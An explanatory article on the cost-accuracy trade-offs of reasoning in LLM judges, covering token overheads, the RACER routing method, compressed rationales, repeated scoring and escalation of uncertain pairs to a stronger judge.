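*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports the overhead of reasoning for Qwen3-4B as 1.8 times the total computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a ratio of about 6.3 for the same model in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. The first figure includes the computation for reading the prompt, while the second compares the tokens consumed during generation, which apparently excludes the prompt.

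An example shows that the two figures are compatible. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 240 without reasoning or 1,500 with it.

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 240 | 1,500 | 6.3 |
| All tokens, roughly proportional to computation | 1,740 | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| Price, with output at five times input | 2,700 | 9,000 | 3.3 |

Neither study reports the last ratio, which someone who pays by the token needs. For someone who owns the hardware, the delay can be longer than total computation suggests, because a model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its output one token at a time.

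The measured overhead also depends on the baseline. A 2,005-token output is 401 times as long as a 5-token verdict, but only about 8 times as long as a 240-token explanation with a verdict. Overhead therefore looks much smaller when a study's "non-reasoning" judge writes an explanation than when it gives only a verdict.

### Where reasoning mode earned its cost

Zhang and colleagues compared the two modes of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs cover coding, mathematics, reasoning and college-level knowledge. On all three benchmarks, the extra tokens improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. Gains were small in safety and knowledge, where reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy.

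The table shows overall results. The last column is the extra output per error avoided, measured in multiples of the output of one non-reasoning judgment.

| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Ratio of tokens | Extra output per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 | 217 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 | 116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 | 95 |

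The smallest judge gained the most accuracy but used the most extra tokens per avoided error, because its output grew nineteenfold. The overhead also varied by dataset. For the 4B judge, it was 3.4 on WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts, and 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a set of synthetic instructions.

In both modes, the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and the non-reasoning prompt added only that it should be short. The experiment therefore tests whether a long reasoning trace is worth paying for when the judge already writes a short rationale. It doesn't show what a rationale adds to a bare verdict.

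Two of the published examples show how the reasoning trace can help or hurt. The first problem required counting factors of 7, including two from 49. The non-reasoning judge preferred the more detailed solution despite its counting error, while the reasoning judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the correct one. The second question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The non-reasoning judge picked the right answer for rather weak reasons, but the reasoning judge's trace led it to a wrong one.

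*SLMJury* seems to contradict the finding on mathematics. Laddha and colleagues compared 10-token verdicts with reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens for 13 small judges. Eight judges were more accurate on mathematics with the short verdicts, and eight were more accurate on general tasks with reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

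The difference is that these judges received a reference answer. Checking a mathematical solution then requires little more than comparing two numbers, so the judge has no calculation for reasoning to improve. The labels also depended only on the final answer, and the quick prompt told the judge to look only at that. A reasoning judge would be marked wrong for rejecting a correct answer because its derivation was flawed. The WinoGrande result is harder to explain, since the judge had the reference there too. The judge may have struggled to match the solution's wording to the right option.

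Developers therefore shouldn't pay for reasoning on every math task. The RewardBench gains came from judges that had to find the error themselves. A developer with reliable reference answers may get equally good verdicts for much less money.

### How RACER decides when to reason

Zhang and colleagues also built RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which switches reasoning on for some items and off for others. Its router is a small neural network that takes a numerical representation of the question and both answers and returns the probability of using reasoning mode. The router runs before the judge, so the user pays for only one of the two modes for each item.

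The router's training data came from running both modes on 40,000 pairs, half from a general collection of preferences and half from mathematics and code, and recording whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.

The router then has to maximise the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget C. A judgment without reasoning costs 1. If one with reasoning costs 6 and the router uses reasoning on a share q of items, the average cost is 1 + 5q, so a budget of 2 allows reasoning on 20% of items and a budget of 4 on 60%.

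A router that meets its budget on the training data can exceed it in a new domain. Suppose reasoning costs 3.4 times as much as a direct verdict in the training data, as on WildGuardMix. A budget of twice the direct-verdict cost then allows reasoning on about 42% of items. If the router keeps the same share on a new set where reasoning costs 4.7 times as much, the average cost rises to about 2.5 times that of a direct verdict, more than a quarter over budget.

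RACER prepares for such changes by training on an unfavourable mixture of the same data. It considers every reweighting of the training items within a fixed distance of the original mixture (measured by KL divergence), and looks for the one with the lowest accuracy and the one with the highest cost. The solutions have a simple approximate form. With r_i as the correctness of item i, c_i as its cost, and r̄ and c̄ as the averages, the weights are

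accuracy weight ∝ exp((r̄ − r_i)/τ), cost weight ∝ exp((c_i − c̄)/τ).

With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, they receive about 40% of the total weight, so the router learns more from the items it currently gets wrong. A smaller τ makes the weights more extreme. The method only reweights existing items, so it can prepare the router for a mixture with more mathematics or more expensive questions, but not for a kind of text missing from the training data.

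Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the router to maximise

weighted accuracy − λ · weighted cost,

plus a small bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. The second raises λ if the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, to zero at the least, if there is money to spare. Ignoring the weights and the bonus, the router should use reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy is greater than λ times the extra cost. In other words, 1/λ is the most it will pay to avoid an error. After 60 passes through the data, Zhang and colleagues keep the version with the highest validation accuracy that stays within budget.

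They prove that the regularised problem has a single best router and that training approaches it at a steady rate. The proof assumes that any blend of two permitted routers is also permitted, which generally isn't true of neural networks with a fixed structure. Zhang and colleagues argue that a similar result holds for networks, up to an approximation error.

### RACER on unfamiliar data

The table compares RACER with three existing routing methods at a budget of 4 on the three benchmarks, which were not in the router's training data. Each cell gives accuracy, then actual cost.

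| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2% at 3.6 | 71.6% at 3.4 | 69.4% at 3.8 | 71.3% at 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% at 3.4 | 84.3% at 2.7 | 84.7% at 3.4 | 84.1% at 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% at 3.9 | 88.9% at 3.4 | 88.2% at 4.1 | 86.8% at 2.6 |

RACER was the most accurate method for every judge, but it often used more tokens. The cleanest comparison is with RouteLLM-MF on the 4B judge, where RACER was 1.1 points more accurate with the same number of tokens. With the 1.7B judge, RouterBench-KNN came within a point of RACER's accuracy while using over a quarter fewer tokens.

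It is unclear how much the worst-case reweighting contributed, because the comparison Zhang and colleagues published doesn't include a version of RACER without any reweighting. In these tests, they reweighted for accuracy but not for cost. They tested the two separately on OffsetBias, another unfamiliar dataset. When the router had trained on more expensive items, reweighting for accuracy gave the best accuracy, and all versions stayed within budget. When it had trained on cheaper items, reweighting for cost kept it within budget but made it less accurate. A developer choosing between the two kinds of reweighting has to guess whether costs will rise or fall.

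The evidence for routing in general is stronger. In another test with two Llama-based models, always using the reasoning model gave 79.9% accuracy at a cost of 4.1, while RACER reached 80.4% at a cost of 2.5. Using the reasoning model as often as RACER did, but on random items, gave 75.0% at a cost of 2.9. Random selection had a higher cost because RACER tended to pick items that needed shorter reasoning. Selective reasoning can be more accurate than constant reasoning because it avoids some of the cases where reasoning turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

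Asking the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason saved almost no tokens, because they chose reasoning for more than 99% of items.

Tie, Luo and colleagues extend routing from two modes to 19 models in *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models*. Their system, R²Eval, chooses an evaluator for each item under limits on accuracy, delay and cost. They report large savings and little loss of agreement with human assessments. They also found that some models were better at judging structured reasoning, while others were more efficient or better suited to writing and roleplay, which supports choosing judges by domain. Better reasoning traces didn't reliably come with better assessments, so a router shouldn't simply prefer the model that writes the most convincing reasons.

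### Shorter rationales

A developer can also keep the rationale but shorten it. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tested 31 prompts on mathematics problems, with instructions such as to be concise or to use only numbers. The table shows accuracy and average output length for two of the models on university-level mathematics.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
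|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 tokens |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 tokens | 78%, 227 tokens |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 tokens | 77%, 130 tokens |
| No proper grammar | 79%, 189 tokens | 77%, 173 tokens |

With 1,500 input tokens, telling GPT-4o to drop proper grammar would cut its total cost by 45% and its accuracy by two points. The effect depends on the model, though. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 74% to 63% when it could use only numbers or equations.

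Lee, Che and Peng propose that each problem has a "token complexity", a minimum number of tokens below which a model fails and above which it succeeds. For one problem the threshold was about 53 tokens. Such thresholds correctly separated successes from failures about 90% of the time or more, but the test was generous because the researchers fitted and evaluated each threshold on the same 31 outputs. They estimate that GPT-4o could match its step-by-step accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 172 tokens instead of 635 if each problem's minimum were known in advance. Asking GPT-4o to be concise reduced the average only to 505.

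These were older models solving problems, so the figures don't transfer directly to judges. ThinknCheck's accuracy did peak at medium rationale lengths, though harder claims may explain part of that pattern. The general idea also suggests choosing the length for each item. *R2-Router* does this for ordinary questions, picking the model and the length of its answer together.

For judges that put the verdict first, the operator can often skip generating the full response. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) tests a procedure that reads the judge's first token and generates a full response only if that token isn't a verdict. This avoided 85.5% of 11,596 generations. However, the shortcut gave the wrong verdict in up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge began with one. The procedure requires access to token probabilities, and the tests covered only open-weight judges with at most 8 billion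 parameters.

### Repeated verdicts

Repeating a short verdict is cheap if the provider charges for the prompt only once. In the example at the start, eight 5-token verdicts from a single request cost 1,700 units, 1.1 times as much as one such verdict. Eight rationales with verdicts cost 7,700 units, 5.0 times as much as one bare verdict. But repeated bare verdicts only estimate the judge's probability of saying "yes", which an operator with access to token probabilities can read from a single run. Repeated rationales also let the judge approach the problem in different ways.

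Lail and Markham tested repeated scoring on RewardBench 2. The judge wrote a short explanation and a score for each of four answers, and was counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than each of the other three. Averaging eight scores per answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at five times the cost. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of that gain.

Much of this improvement came from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, and had earned half credit, the gain would have been about two points instead of ten. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the value of repetition depends on whether ties are a problem for the user.

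Repeating a cheaper judge worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight scores and a one-sentence criterion for each category reached 85.8%, at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score. It reached 68.1% in its worst category and 94.0% in its best, compared with 34.0% and 87.3% for GPT-5.4 with one score. Lail and Markham give no single-score result for Haiku, so some of this difference may come from the choice of model. All the judges had reasoning effort set to none, and Lail and Markham note that reasoning might serve the same purpose as repetition.

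The criterion cost almost nothing, but it didn't help everywhere. It raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy on mathematics by 12.0 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 7.2. With eight scores, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 13.7 points.

Instead of repeating every item equally, Saha and colleagues spend more on items whose scores vary. Their algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first scores every item a fixed number of times to estimate its variance. It then repeatedly chooses the item with the highest value of

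estimated variance / number of scores so far,

using a cautiously high estimate of the variance. Suppose three items have variances of 4, 1 and 1, and there is money for 12 scores. Dividing them equally leaves the first item's average with a variance of 4/4 = 1. Dividing them 8, 2 and 2 gives every average a variance of 0.5.

Saha and colleagues simulated the method on 1,000 answers with ratings from two small models. Their claim that it needs about half as many scores as equal allocation for the same worst-case error held in only four of the eight combinations of model and rating criterion. In the other four, the error was 6% to 22% higher with 50,000 adaptively allocated scores than with 100,000 equally allocated ones. Even 50,000 scores means 50 per answer, and the initial phase alone used about 20 per answer, which is more than most users of LLM judges could justify.

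Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, add a choice of judges with different prices. For each item, the best judge is the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. In the opening example, this rule would choose the 2,000-token trace only if it reduced the variance of scores at least 7.6-fold compared with a bare verdict. In *MCJudgeBench*, however, reasoning made repeated verdicts less consistent for three of the four judges.

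But the rule, like ROBIN-HOOD, assumes that every judge's scores average out to the true quality. A judge that overlooks the same arithmetic error every time has no variance, so both methods would treat it as ideal. Repeating the judgment reduces noise, but correcting consistent mistakes requires spending the money on better reasoning, more evidence or a different judge.

### Sending uncertain items to a stronger judge

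*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast model that scores pairs of responses without writing anything and a slow judge, DeepSeek-R1, that reasons before it decides. The fast model also estimates how far each pair lies from its training data. If this measure of uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, whose answers differ in style in ways that can mislead a judge.

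| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 59.5% | 54.2% | 91.2% | 68.0% | 37.0 points |
| Most uncertain 26.7% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.7% | 92.6% | 76.6% | 23.9 points |
| Most uncertain 44.1% | 73.2% | 83.5% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.9% | 19.5 points |
| Random 44.1% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 91.6% | 77.1% | 21.7 points |
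| All | 76.8% | 95.7% | 87.8% | 92.0% | 88.1% | 18.9 points |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 reduced the spread almost as much as sending all of them, and it raised the score in the weakest domain from 54.2% to 73.2%. Most of the improvement was in mathematics and code, where the Qwen3 judges also gained most from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is also a much larger model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to its reasoning.

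Counting calls slightly overstates the advantage of choosing pairs by uncertainty, because uncertain pairs take longer to judge. On RewardBench, sending 24% of pairs to the judge, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. In about the same time, the system could send 42% of pairs chosen at random and reach 89.1%. The advantage over random choice is therefore 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 for an equal number of calls.

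A poor measure of uncertainty can erase the savings from spending more only on uncertain cases. Lail and Markham used the variation between a small judge's scores to decide when to consult a larger one, but it predicted errors only slightly better than chance. Their adaptive version reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging eight scores from the small judge reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. Replacing one of the four answers' scores also rarely changed which answer won.

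### What falling prices change

If input and output prices both fall by 90%, the 10,000 judgments with a reasoning trace cost $35 instead of $346, but they still cost 7.6 times as much as bare verdicts. Lail and Markham report relative costs for this reason. The ratio changes only if one price falls faster than the other or models use more or fewer tokens. If output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens instead of five, a judgment with a trace would cost 8.8 times as much as a bare verdict.

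Lower token prices can change the decision even though the ratio stays the same, because the harm from a wrong verdict doesn't fall with the price. At a tenth of the price, avoiding an error in the ordinary-chat example costs 30 cents instead of $3.00. A user who values an avoided error at $1 should then pay for reasoning there as well as in mathematics. Lower prices don't justify reasoning in domains where it makes the verdicts worse.
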